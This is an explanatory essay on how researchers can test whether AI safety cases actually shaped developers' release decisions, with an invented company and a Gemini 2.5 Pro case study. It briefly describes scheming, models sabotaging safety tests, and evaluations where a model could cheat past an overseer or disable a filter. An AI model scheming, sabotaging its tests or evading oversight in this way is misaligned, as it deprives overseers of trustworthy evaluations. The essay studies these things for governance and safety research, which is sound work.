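# How to Tell Whether a Safety Case Influenced an AI Developer's Release Decision

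## What would it mean for a safety case to influence a release decision?

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually publish, at or near a release, an explanation of why they consider the model safe enough for people to use. The most structured form of explanation is the safety case, which AI developers borrowed from industries where a failure can kill. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

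A reader can check a safety case for errors but cannot tell from the text whether its reasoning changed the release decision or whether the company decided on other grounds and then wrote a defence. Political scientists face the same problem when they ask whether an expert assessment influenced a government's decision, and they have two case-study methods for it. Congruence analysis compares the predictions of each rival explanation with what an observer can see in a case. Process tracing looks within a single case for the evidence that each step of a proposed process would have left. Both methods first require a definition of "influence" precise enough that evidence could count against a claim that it occurred.

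### The documents and the people who approve them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide it into four parts and fill them in for an imagined model. The objective is to keep risk below a set level, in their example a one-in-ten-million yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test reports and the findings of outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope is the setting where the argument holds, here a service open to anyone with a free online account. Under this definition, test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they make the risk acceptable.

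Developers rarely publish anything that complete. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published three sketches of safety cases for future models, in a post that warned that a full one could run to hundreds of pages and that none of the three fully dealt with the danger of a model sabotaging the tests meant to catch it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Most published safety reasoning is looser, such as the passages of argument in a longer document about a model. The question of influence applies to that reasoning too, but when a company never wrote out the argument step by step, it is hard to tell which step changed anyone's mind.

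The longer document is usually a system card (some companies call it a model card), which a developer publishes to describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before release. It covers all of the developer's advanced models, while a safety case covers one. Buhl and colleagues hold that a real safety case must defend the danger thresholds in the framework as well as argue that the model stays below them.

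A release decision is the choice to make a model available, to whom, when and with what safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it similarly, as deciding whether, how and under what conditions people outside the company get the system. Because the decision has several parts, a safety case could change one without changing the others. Internal use, where a company's own staff work with a model, is a separate decision that often comes earlier, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies make it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and release) and says that a model needs a safety review to pass from one to the next.

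Companies differ in who writes and who approves a safety case. Anthropic sets out much of its reasoning in Risk Reports, which cover all its released models and which it plans to publish every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, in-house experts draft the report, colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. The chief executive and the officer decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next, so a single approval can cover both the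 reasoning and the release.

OpenAI has kept those two judgments apart. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. The group can support release, ask for more testing or ask for stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This split helps researchers because a recommendation that leadership overruled would leave evidence that a joint approval would not. But this description may be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, and by November OpenAI said only that the group "may" review its determinations.

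People who propose safety cases for AI want them to serve several purposes. Buhl and colleagues want leaders to use them when deciding on a release, staff to use them to manage risk afterwards, and users and governments to take reassurance from them. Regulators could use them to check compliance. Anthropic also wants outside reviewers to see nearly unredacted Risk Reports and publish their criticism, but it asks for that criticism within 30 days of sending the report out, so it can easily arrive after executives have approved the report. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account of the policy by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Risk Reports also let the company signal that it finds industry-wide risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed, and a report can serve that purpose without having influenced that decision.

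Because a safety case can serve so many purposes, a public-facing tone is weak evidence about whether leaders used its reasoning in private. General claims of effectiveness don't help much either. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners in older industries mostly believe they do. OpenAI says that its new requirements, which include safety cases, "slow the pace of model releases". This is a claim of influence, and OpenAI has the best access to the facts but also an obvious interest in the answer.

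### Soundness, rule-keeping and influence

Discussions of safety cases tend to conflate three questions: whether the safety case is sound, whether the developer followed its stated rules, and whether the safety case changed what the developer did.

Most expert criticism of safety cases is about whether they are sound, including the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Feakins and colleagues similarly object to a published template in which a claim about cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Such findings don't bear on influence, because leaders can ignore a sound safety case or, arguably worse, base a release on an unsound one.

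It is easier to check whether a company followed its own rules than whether a safety case influenced a release, and companies report on their compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal. These lapses don't show whether the test results affected any release decision. The February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also promises a roughly yearly third-party review, which will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could truthfully confirm that experts drafted the safety case, colleagues commented on it and the chief executive approved it, in that order, even if the chief executive had promised investors a launch date months before.

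The criticism of safety cases most relevant to influence is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a safety case that is merely a rubber stamp. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers are drifting towards it, because work on AI safety cases concentrates on justifying a finished model at the point of release. In older industries, engineers start the case with the first design and maintain it until they retire the system. The critics grant that researchers in the field do not set out to write rubber stamps, and their criticism is of an approach, so it is not evidence about any particular release. But a safety case started after training has ended can influence only whether and when the company releases the model, who gets it and what safeguards surround it, because it is too late to change how the company trained it.

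### Four accounts of one release

In this invented example, a company called Harrow finishes testing a model on 3 March. The safety team completes its safety case on 20 March, and leadership formally approves release on 24 March. On 2 April Harrow releases the model to verified business customers only, with a filter on questions about dangerous biology. Two weeks later it publishes a version of the safety case. At least four different histories fit this record.

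In one scenario, Harrow's leaders had told the safety team in January that they would not release the model until reviewers accepted the safety case, and they meant it. This is the gating account, in which the release waited for the safety case and would not have gone ahead if the case had failed.

Or suppose Harrow was always going to release the model that spring. While writing the safety case, the team found that it could not show the filter would stop anonymous users who open new accounts as fast as the company closes old ones, so leadership limited the release to verified businesses. The shaping account covers situations like this, where the release would have happened anyway but the safety case changed its timing, scope or safeguards.

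In a less flattering version, the chief executive had agreed the April date and the business-only launch with a commercial partner in January, and the safety team wrote the safety case to meet that date. The draft required the filter to block 95% of dangerous questions. When the filter blocked 91%, somebody changed the required figure to 90%. On the justification account, the company decides first, then fits the safety case, or the standard the case has to meet, to that decision.

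In the last history, Harrow's leaders looked at the raw test results on 5 March and saw that the model gave some worrying answers on biology and that the filter caught most of them. They immediately decided on a filtered release to verified businesses. The safety team wrote up the same results and reached the same conclusion. On this common-source account, the tests led to both the safety case and the decision, and the leaders could have made the decision without opening the case.

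What separates the accounts is what would have happened otherwise.

| Account | Had reviewers rejected the case | Had the tests gone badly |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | No release | No release, because the case would have failed |
| Shaping | Release, but later, narrower or with other safeguards | Release with changes prompted by the case |
| Justification | Same release, with a rewritten case or a lower standard | Same release, with a more strained case |
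| Common-source | Same release | A different release or none, whatever the safety team wrote |

Researchers cannot observe these alternatives, so they have to infer them from the evidence people left behind. The common-source account is easy to overlook and probably the hardest to exclude because, to an outsider, a company that takes its test results seriously looks much like one that takes its safety case seriously. To credit the case itself, a researcher needs to find something it added to the results, such as the gap in the filter that Harrow's team noticed only when it tried to write the argument down. Different accounts can also hold for different parts of one decision. A commercial deal might fix the date while the safety case determines who gets access, so it makes sense to examine each part separately.

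The usual way of classifying kinds of influence goes back to Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how officials used research from the 1970s onward. In instrumental use, a finding changes a specific decision, which includes both gating and shaping. In conceptual use, research changes how people think about a problem without an identifiable effect on any one decision. For example, Harrow's leaders might read the case and release the model exactly as planned, but become worried enough about anonymous accounts to order different tests for the next model. A study of this release alone would miss that influence, and Weiss thought such slow effects were more common than instrumental use.

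Symbolic use means citing research to support a position one already holds, as happens on the justification account. It can still have consequences. If Harrow's board was wavering and the chief executive used the case to persuade it, then the case affected whether the release happened, even though it never changed the chief executive's mind. Anyone who makes a claim about influence therefore has to specify whose decision they mean.

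### Four dates

Four dates in Harrow's record matter: when the tests finished, when the internal case was complete, when the company decided on release, and when it published the case. Outsiders generally see only when the case was published and when the model was released, so they have to recover the first three dates from internal records such as minutes and version histories.

An argument cannot influence a decision that is already final. If Harrow's leaders had irrevocably settled every part of the release before anyone showed them any of the reasoning, the safety case neither gated nor shaped it. But leaders can act on a draft, or on a conversation with its author, so a case completed on 26 March could still have influenced an approval on 24 March. The real decision may also come weeks before the formal approval, for example when the chief executive agrees to a release date in January.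 Engineers who expect to defend a model in a safety case in March may build the filter in February. The requirement to write a case would then have influenced the release before any case existed, and a careful researcher would attribute the influence to the requirement rather than the document.

A safety case can also precede a release decision without influencing it. In all four Harrow histories, the team completes the case on 20 March and leadership approves release on 24 March, but the case makes a difference in only two. When company policy requires that order, as Anthropic's does for Risk Reports, the order is mostly evidence that the company followed its policy.

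The publication date is even weaker evidence. A case published on release day may have been written after the company decided to release the model, and one published later may have been written long before it appeared. Anthropic gives each Risk Report a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and it may remove material for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons before publishing. In February 2026 it published the "external-facing version" of a report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that there is also an internal version. A model released between two Risk Reports may wait months to appear in one, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

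Some reasoning published after a decision was also written after it. Under its policy, Anthropic looks back at certain decisions on internal use made between reports and discusses whether they still appear reasonable in light of new information. That review cannot have influenced the decisions it covers. The same Risk Report may also contain an assessment that executives read before they approved a release, and both passages will have the same publication date.

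## What can be learned by comparing the safety case with the release?

If a safety case influenced a release decision, the release should roughly match the case's recommendations. In congruence analysis, a researcher checks for that match and then considers what else could have produced it. The method suits outsiders because it doesn't depend on meeting minutes or interviews.

### A method for studying leaders' beliefs

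Alexander George, an American political scientist, wanted to know whether leaders' beliefs about world politics shaped their decisions. A president who believes that rivals back down under pressure may threaten one because of that belief, or he may be giving in to his party or his generals and would have made the threat whatever he believed. George wrote about this problem in a 1979 essay and later developed a general method with Andrew Bennett. In this method, a researcher takes a theory, establishes whether the cause it names was present in a case, works out what should have followed if the theory is right, and checks whether it did.

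George and Bennett take a match to mean only that the cause may have mattered. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War*, which they admire, shows how much work remains after finding a match. Khong asked whether American leaders in 1965 used historical analogies to decide what to do in Vietnam or only to justify decisions they had already made, which is very close to the question about safety cases. He worked out what each of three analogies (Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu) implied about the stakes, the right response, and that response's morality, chances of success and dangers. Then he compared these implications with the options in front of the president.

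The Munich and Korean analogies both supported bombing North Vietnam. Both fitted heavy, continuous bombing as well as the gradual campaign that the United States chose, so Khong could not tell from the match alone which analogy had mattered. Of the two, only the Korean analogy suggested that escalation could bring China into the war. Khong concluded that the Korean analogy had more influence, and he used archives and interviews to show that policymakers really did fear Chinese intervention.

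### What else could explain the match?

In the invented example of Harrow, the safety case supports releasing a model to verified businesses with a filter, and Harrow does exactly that. The release matches the case in all four histories, including the two in which the case made no difference. George and Bennett give several questions to ask about a match like this.

A match between a supposed cause and an outcome is spurious if some third thing produced both. On the common-source account, the test results produced both Harrow's safety case and its release decision, so the match between them is spurious.

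They also ask whether the cause has causal priority or only passes along the effect of something earlier. Suppose Harrow's policy forbids any release without a safety case. The chief executive agrees in January to an April launch, then orders the team to write the case. The release could not have happened without the case, but the case exists because of the January decision, so it may explain nothing on its own. That depends on whether the reviewers were free to reject it. If they were, the January decision did not fully determine what happened in March, and the case helps explain the release.

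A cause may also lack what George and Bennett call causal depth, meaning that something else would have produced the outcome without it. Harrow's commercial partner might have had enough leverage to get the model in April with or without a safety case.

A researcher can test whether a safety case was necessary for a release by looking for a similar release made without one. If Harrow released its previous model on the same terms without writing a safety case, a safety case is not necessary for that kind of release. Where no comparable release exists, the researcher has to imagine one, and George and Bennett advise modesty about the result. If the grounds for calling a cause necessary are weak, it is better to claim only that it made the outcome more likely.

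Finally, the researcher should consider which other release decisions would also have matched the safety case. A case that concludes "this model cannot cause severe harm" fits a release in March or June, free or paid, so it can't explain why the company chose one of these over the others. A case that concludes "this model is safe for verified customers only, until we can block repeat accounts" fits far fewer releases, so a release that matches it is stronger evidence that the case influenced the decision.

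### Comparing several accounts with one release

George's procedure can start from a single theory, so a researcher can easily find a match and stop. Joachim Blatter and Markus Haverland developed a version that makes this harder. As Blatter explains in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* (2012), the researcher selects several theories, ideally before choosing the case, and derives a set of expectations from each. The researcher then lists which of each theory's expectations the evidence confirms and which it contradicts. One theory may explain the case best, or a combination may. Blatter advises against blending the theories in advance, since a blend can fit almost any evidence.

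Facts that every theory predicts don't help in choosing between them. George and Bennett (2005), in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, show how to find more useful evidence, using Scott Sagan's research on the safety of nuclear weapons. Sagan compared two theories about hazardous technology, one fairly optimistic about well-run organisations and the other predicting accidents however well they were run. Both allowed for a serious accident, and many of their predictions overlapped. He therefore looked for episodes, several of them in the Cuban Missile Crisis, where the theories gave different predictions about how safe the weapons would be and why. He also chose a setting that favoured the optimistic theory, since American forces had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accidental war. The near misses he found there were stronger evidence for the pessimistic theory than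 the same incidents in a badly run organisation would have been.

By this reasoning, a theory gets its strongest support from a case where it seemed least likely to hold and its rivals all predicted something else. For the gating account, that would be a company that held back a model because of a gap in its safety argument, even though the test results were clean and a commercial partner was impatient for the release. An on-schedule release of a harmless-looking model with a favourable safety case barely tests the account.

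For an AI release, the procedure might go like this:

1. Choose one part of the decision to explain, such as the date or who gets access.
2. Write down what each account predicts about that part before looking closely at the record. George and Bennett point out that almost no scholars predicted the Soviet collapse, yet many later found more than enough causes for it.
3. Collect the dated facts and note who supplied each one.
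4. For every account, mark each fact as a match, a contradiction or neither.
5. Set aside the facts that all the accounts predict.
6. Ask of any account that is still standing whether its matches are spurious, whether something earlier explains them, and whether the release would have happened anyway.

The predictions for the second step will differ in detail from one company to another, but the four accounts imply something like the following.

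| Account | Order of events | Release conditions | Treatment of bad results | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | Leaders see the reasoning before they commit to release | Users, uses and safeguards stay within what the case covers | Release waits until the team repairs the argument, or never happens | If the case collapses, the company withdraws or suspends access |
| Shaping | Leaders see the reasoning before they settle the condition it changed, though perhaps after they fix the date | At least one condition answers a gap in the case and is hard to explain otherwise | Release goes ahead later, to fewer people or with more safeguards | Conditions tighten or loosen as the reasoning changes |
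| Justification | Leaders commit first, and the team then finishes the case or adjusts its standard | Conditions follow the business plan, and the case covers whatever the plan requires | The team rewords the claim, moves the threshold or omits the result | The case catches up with the product, and access stays the same |
| Common-source | Test results come before the decision, while the case may come before or after it | Conditions follow the test results, including any the case leaves out | Leaders react to the results before anyone has written the argument | New test results change access, whatever the state of the case |

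The order of events means the order inside the company, which publication dates do not reveal.

### A worked example: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card in late March 2025, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The first version's label, "03-25", suggests a launch date of 25 March. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, told the reporters that testing had taken place before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

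Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. It had scores for measures such as how often the model broke content rules, but no results on dangerous capabilities, which Google promised to report soon. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". By 9 May Google had updated the card to include the missing results. The updated card also cited, as already published, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, the paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind that contains the safety case. The paper is dated that same month. The public could therefore use the model about three weeks before they could read a model card and five or six weeks before they could read the safety case.

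The safety case argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It claims that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so, and would also need situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting it runs in. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating if an overseer doesn't notice. In one situational awareness test, it may have to switch off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email. According to the updated card, the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model was below the relevant danger threshold in its safety framework.

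*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this safety case by six outside reviewers. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They report limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They praised the safety case for being unusually explicit about its argument but found many problems with it. For instance, they disputed the premise that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth being involved. They also judged that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the stealth or awareness to do harm in real use.

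The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on the release or had published it as exploratory research. Google DeepMind's safety framework and a later version of the model card gave conflicting evidence. The card cited the safety case and stated that the model had not reached an alert threshold, which suggests that the safety case supported a decision. The framework required an acceptable assessment before any external release but called its own approach to misalignment exploratory. That edition of the framework also dates from September 2025, after both the launch and the paper. When the reviewers each wrote down why Google DeepMind might have published the safety case, they collected 14 possible purposes, including supporting a release decision, setting industry standards, pre-empting criticism and avoiding regulation.

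The reviewers mainly assessed whether the argument was sound. A researcher interested in influence can compare the same public facts with the four accounts.

Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 before the paper was published. It may have waited for a draft, but that draft probably didn't contain the published figures. In the May card, Google says it had updated the scheming results using new versions of the tests, so anyone who saw scheming results in March probably saw older ones. Google also cites tests on the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, as a reason for confidence, because they had suggested that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the danger thresholds. Executives could have relied on that argument in March without any scheming results for 2.5.

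Google had already run an earlier version of the scheming tests on Gemini 2.0, which is also evidence against the simplest version of the justification account, that Google invented the tests after the launch to answer its critics. Google could still have written the safety case under pressure, and the sequence of press criticism, a thin model card and then fuller results fits that explanation. But Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the launch announcement did not mention safety, and the announcement was the obvious place to use the safety case if Google had wanted it to justify the launch.

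**Release conditions.** The safety case matches the conditions of the release poorly. According to Barrett and colleagues, it is about "internal deployment", and they could not establish whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The paper suggests that the analysis could extend further but does not consider how public use would differ. The safety case might have influenced a decision about internal use, but it is a strange basis for releasing the model to the public, and neither the April nor the May card links any condition of the release to it.

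According to both cards, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed results from "assurance evaluations" and "made release decisions". People outside the model team carry out these evaluations, which largely check whether a model follows content policies. A sentence or two in a model card probably doesn't cover everything the council considered, but if it does, the council based its decisions on test results and the scheming argument played no part.

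**Treatment of bad results.** Google reported no bad result on scheming, so all four accounts predict a release and the comparison can't distinguish between them. The closest thing to a bad result was in cybersecurity, where the March version reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets this threshold well below the actual danger level as an early warning. In response, Google planned more frequent tests and sped up work on safeguards. It also repeated some of the cyber tests on the next version, labelled "05-06", but didn't repeat tests in areas where the March version had raised no alert. Test results therefore seem to have changed what Google did, at least about further testing, and this didn't require a published safety case. That fits the common-source account, but it is evidence about what happened after the launch, and Google did not disclose when it learned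 of the cyber result.

The scheming tests are more likely to have influenced the May version than the March one. Google reasoned that because the March version had not reached the alert threshold for scheming, its successor was unlikely to reach the danger level. The tests on the March version came before the May version, so they could have influenced its release. But Google could equally have written this reasoning for a version it was going to release anyway. When Google revised the scheming figures, its conclusion stayed the same. The justification account predicts this, but the other accounts can explain it just as easily if the new figures were still reassuring.

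| Account | What the public facts contradict | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | The March launch waited for the published paper | The council waited for an unpublished draft or a briefing |
| Shaping | The published paper set the conditions of the March launch | A draft changed some condition in March, or the paper affected a later version |
| Justification | Google devised the scheming tests after the launch to defend it | Google chose the date first and later built an argument from tests it already had |
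| Common-source | Nothing | Test results persuaded the council, and researchers turned some of them into a paper |

A fifth possibility is that the researchers wrote the paper to advance their field, without intending to inform or defend the release. The paper's internal scope and lack of detail both fit this reading. Barrett and colleagues found no definition of severe harm, no description of the system beyond the model and no statement of what would make the argument stop applying. A team writing for executives deciding whether to approve a launch would normally need all three. But the reviewers consider such gaps typical of the field at present, so documents used for real decisions may have them too.

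Judging from the public facts, the paper most likely had little or no influence on the March launch. This conclusion deserves modest confidence because it rests mostly on the paper's scope and on Google's short description of its own council. A single email showing that the council had asked for the scheming results before approving the launch would overturn it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask developers to state explicitly what a safety case is for and which decisions it supports, and one sentence of this kind from Google could have removed much of the uncertainty.

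### Would more releases help?

A single match between a safety case and a release might be a coincidence, but repeated matches are harder to dismiss. Stephen Walker studied Henry Kissinger's negotiations with North Vietnam and found that Kissinger's actions repeatedly fitted his beliefs. Walker also argued that someone else in the same post would probably have acted differently, which made it less plausible that the job or the situation explained everything. A researcher could look for a similar pattern across one developer's releases. If the developer narrowed access whenever the safety argument was weak, even when the test results were similar, the common-source account would be harder to defend.

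There are too few public safety cases to compare companies on a larger scale yet, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with voluntary commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards, including the one on public reporting that critics accused Google of breaking with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

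Wang and colleagues based these scores only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. One item comes close to measuring influence. A company earns the point by reporting on the adversarial testing it used to judge whether a model was fit for deployment, even if the testing did not affect that judgment.

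A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that signed earlier tended to score better. Apple, which scored lowest, had signed only five months before the cut-off. Signing early may have made companies more careful, but the top six include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which can afford large safety and policy teams and might have published the same material without any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether they would have acted differently without it.

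## How does process tracing test whether the reasoning changed the decision?

Congruence analysis compares a safety case with the release that followed it, while process tracing examines what happened in between, most of which congruence analysis skips. If a safety case changed a decision, someone worked out the reasoning, and someone with authority came across it and then did something they would not otherwise have done. These steps tend to leave traces, such as an email, a revised launch plan or a cancelled booking. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines the method as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", which a researcher selects and analyses in light of particular questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to tell one explanation from another.

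A dispute about the 2000 American presidential election shows how well this can work. Television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida while people were still voting in the Panhandle, the western end of the state, where clocks are an hour behind. John Lott concluded from a statistical analysis of the voting figures that George W. Bush had lost at least 10,000 votes because of the announcement. The political scientist Henry Brady instead asked what would have had to happen for Bush to lose a single vote. Someone planning to vote in the last ten minutes would have had to hear the announcement and stay at home because of it. As Blatter recounts, Brady calculated that the announcement could have influenced only 4,200 people and that Bush may have lost between 28 and 224 votes as a result. Much of the gap between the two estimates arises because the announcement couldn't have influenced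 people who had already voted.

A researcher can treat a safety case the same way, by listing what must have happened if it influenced the release.

### From the tests to the release

The gating account, in which Harrow's release depended on the safety case, implies a chain of events, each involving particular people.

| Link | Who does what | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and test the filter | Dated logs, including failed and repeated runs |
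| Write-up | Evaluators report the results to the safety team, bad ones included | An internal report older than the case |
| Drafting | The safety team argues from the results to a claim about a specific release | Drafts in which the claim changes as the team finds gaps |
| Challenge | Reviewers who did not write the case look for flaws and can reject it | Written objections, replies and revisions |
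| Receipt | The chief executive reads the case, or hears a briefing on it, before committing to release | A briefing note, a file-access log, questions about particular passages |
| Alternatives | Leaders discuss delay, narrower access and no release at all | An options paper, a draft letter warning the partner of a delay |
| Decision | The chief executive approves release because reviewers accepted the case | Minutes or a message giving that reason |
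| Implementation | Engineers and sales staff apply the limits that the case assumes | Filter settings, identity checks, refused customers |

Harrow's staff run the tests, write up the results and draft a case in all four histories, so evidence of that work does little to show which history happened. The histories start to differ when somebody challenges the case. If reviewers could have stopped the launch, other people in the company should have prepared for that. A sales team that promised every customer an April start, with no plan for missing it, probably didn't believe that reviewers could stop the launch.

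If one link never happened, the gating account fails, at least in this form. But a link may have happened even if the researcher finds no evidence of it. The chief executive may have heard the argument on the phone, or the briefing note may be in an archive the researcher can't access. Missing evidence counts against a link only when the event would normally have left a trace and the researcher has looked where that trace should be.

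Collier stresses that researchers must describe separate moments well before they can say anything about change. To show that the case narrowed Harrow's release, a researcher needs to know what the plan for access was before leaders saw the reasoning. If a launch plan from early March already said "verified businesses only," there would be no change in access for the case to explain. Published accounts of a release usually describe only the final arrangement.

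Another reason to work with small links is that events close together in time are easier to connect, often through generalisations so ordinary that nobody disputes them (Mahoney 2012, *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*). It is hard to show directly that Harrow could not have released its model without an accepted safety case, but easier to show that the release needed the chief executive's signature and that the chief executive would not have signed without the reviewers' acceptance. If both of these smaller claims are true, the larger one follows.

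The gating account fails if the commercial partner could have got the model in April anyway. A contract signed in January would not prove that by itself, because companies sometimes break contracts and pay damages. The researcher would also need evidence that Harrow's leaders treated this one as binding.

The implementation of a release deserves more attention than it usually gets, because its details can help identify their cause. Wang (2026) argues that different causes may produce the same general type of outcome but usually give it different features, which a researcher can compare with the predictions of each hypothesis. Suppose Harrow limits each customer to 200 questions a day, and the safety team first calculated that number while working out how long an attacker would need to get past the filter. Neither the test results alone nor the business plan would have led to that number.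 Wang offers this approach as a partial solution to establishing causes within a single case. It would not help with a release without such distinctive details.

The justification account has its own chain, which starts earlier. The chief executive's January promise to the partner should have left a contract or a message. A manager then asks the safety team for a case and sets a deadline by counting back from the launch, so the request should include the launch date. Somebody lowers the filter's target, and the version history should show that this happened after the disappointing test result. Finally, leaders approve the release without discussing any alternative. A researcher who looks only for the traces of gating might never ask to see the January correspondence.

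### How much can one trace prove?

Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, distinguished four tests that evidence can provide. Bennett later classified them by whether a hypothesis has to pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Collier sets out the consequences like this:

- A hypothesis that passes a straw-in-the-wind test becomes a little more plausible, and one that fails becomes a little less so.
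- A hypothesis has to pass a hoop test to survive. Failing eliminates it, while passing keeps it in contention and somewhat weakens its rivals.
- Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis and substantially weakens its rivals. Failing weakens the hypothesis only somewhat.
- Passing a doubly decisive test confirms a hypothesis and eliminates its rivals, and failing eliminates the hypothesis.

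Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse's trainer, John Straker. Holmes learns that Straker was carrying a bill for an expensive dress that his wife had never heard of. The bill is a straw in the wind, because it suggests that Straker might have needed money and had a motive to interfere with his own horse. Somebody had drugged a stable boy's supper, and because the maid brought the food from Straker's house, the plan must have started there. Collier treats this as a smoking gun for that step in the plot. Another suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, fails a hoop test because he seems too timid to have struck the savage blow that killed Straker. No single clue is enough to identify the killer, but Holmes rules out the human suspects and concludes that the horse kicked Straker.

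The clue about Simpson also shows that how we classify evidence depends on the investigator's assumptions. His timid manner proves him innocent if timid people never commit savage murders, but it is only a straw in the wind if they rarely do. Similarly, if Harrow finished its safety case two days after approving the release, that timing rules out the gating account if Harrow's leaders approve models only on a finished case, but weakens it much less if they routinely work from drafts. The researcher has to find out how the company normally behaves before deciding what kind of test the timing provides.

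Collier calls the four categories a useful heuristic and warns against applying them rigidly. Logs can be incomplete and a minute-taker can misunderstand a discussion, so real tests only approximate "eliminates" and "confirms". Other methodologists have since replaced the categories with continuous scales that let researchers quantify a test's strength.

Mahoney adds that passing a hoop test is stronger evidence when what the hypothesis requires is unusual. He takes an example from research by Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala. If women there had high status, they should have had relatively high literacy and survival rates. Such rates were unusual in India at the time, so finding them in Kerala gave the hypothesis real support, even though it was only a hoop test. Harrow's safety case existed before the final approval, but that is a much easier test to pass because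 company policy requires that order for every model. A harder test would be whether the chief executive spent two hours questioning the people who wrote the safety case before approving the release, if chief executives rarely do that.

Some smoking-gun tests are also easier to pass than others, and failing an easy one weakens a hypothesis more than failing a hard one. If Harrow's minutes rarely give reasons for delays, the lack of any reference to the safety case is only weak evidence that it had no influence. But if the minutes give detailed reasons for every other delay that year and attribute this one to a shortage of computer chips, the missing reference counts heavily against the claim that the safety case caused the delay.

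Researchers can apply the same tests to simpler factual questions, such as whether the chief executive read the case at all. Mahoney recommends thinking about how the event relates to the trace. If opening the file always creates a log entry, a missing entry means that nobody opened it, so the log provides a hoop test. A handwritten objection from the chief executive to a calculation on page 14 is a smoking gun, because the chief executive could hardly have written it without reading the page. Showing that reading the case changed the decision requires separate evidence.

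The table below classifies some findings a researcher might make about Harrow. They come from different versions of the story and could not all be true.

| Finding | Account under test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team completed the case before the final approval | Gating | Passes a hoop test | A release can't wait for a case that doesn't exist, but policy may require this order anyway |
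| Nobody with power over the release met any of the reasoning before the company was committed | Gating and shaping | Both fail a hoop test | The case cannot have changed those people's decision, although the duty to write one may have affected engineers |
| Minutes record a two-week delay because the case did not cover repeat accounts | Gating or shaping | Passes a smoking-gun test | The minutes name a gap that the team discovered by writing the case |
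| A press statement credits the safety case | Gating or shaping | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test | The company would like to say this whatever happened |
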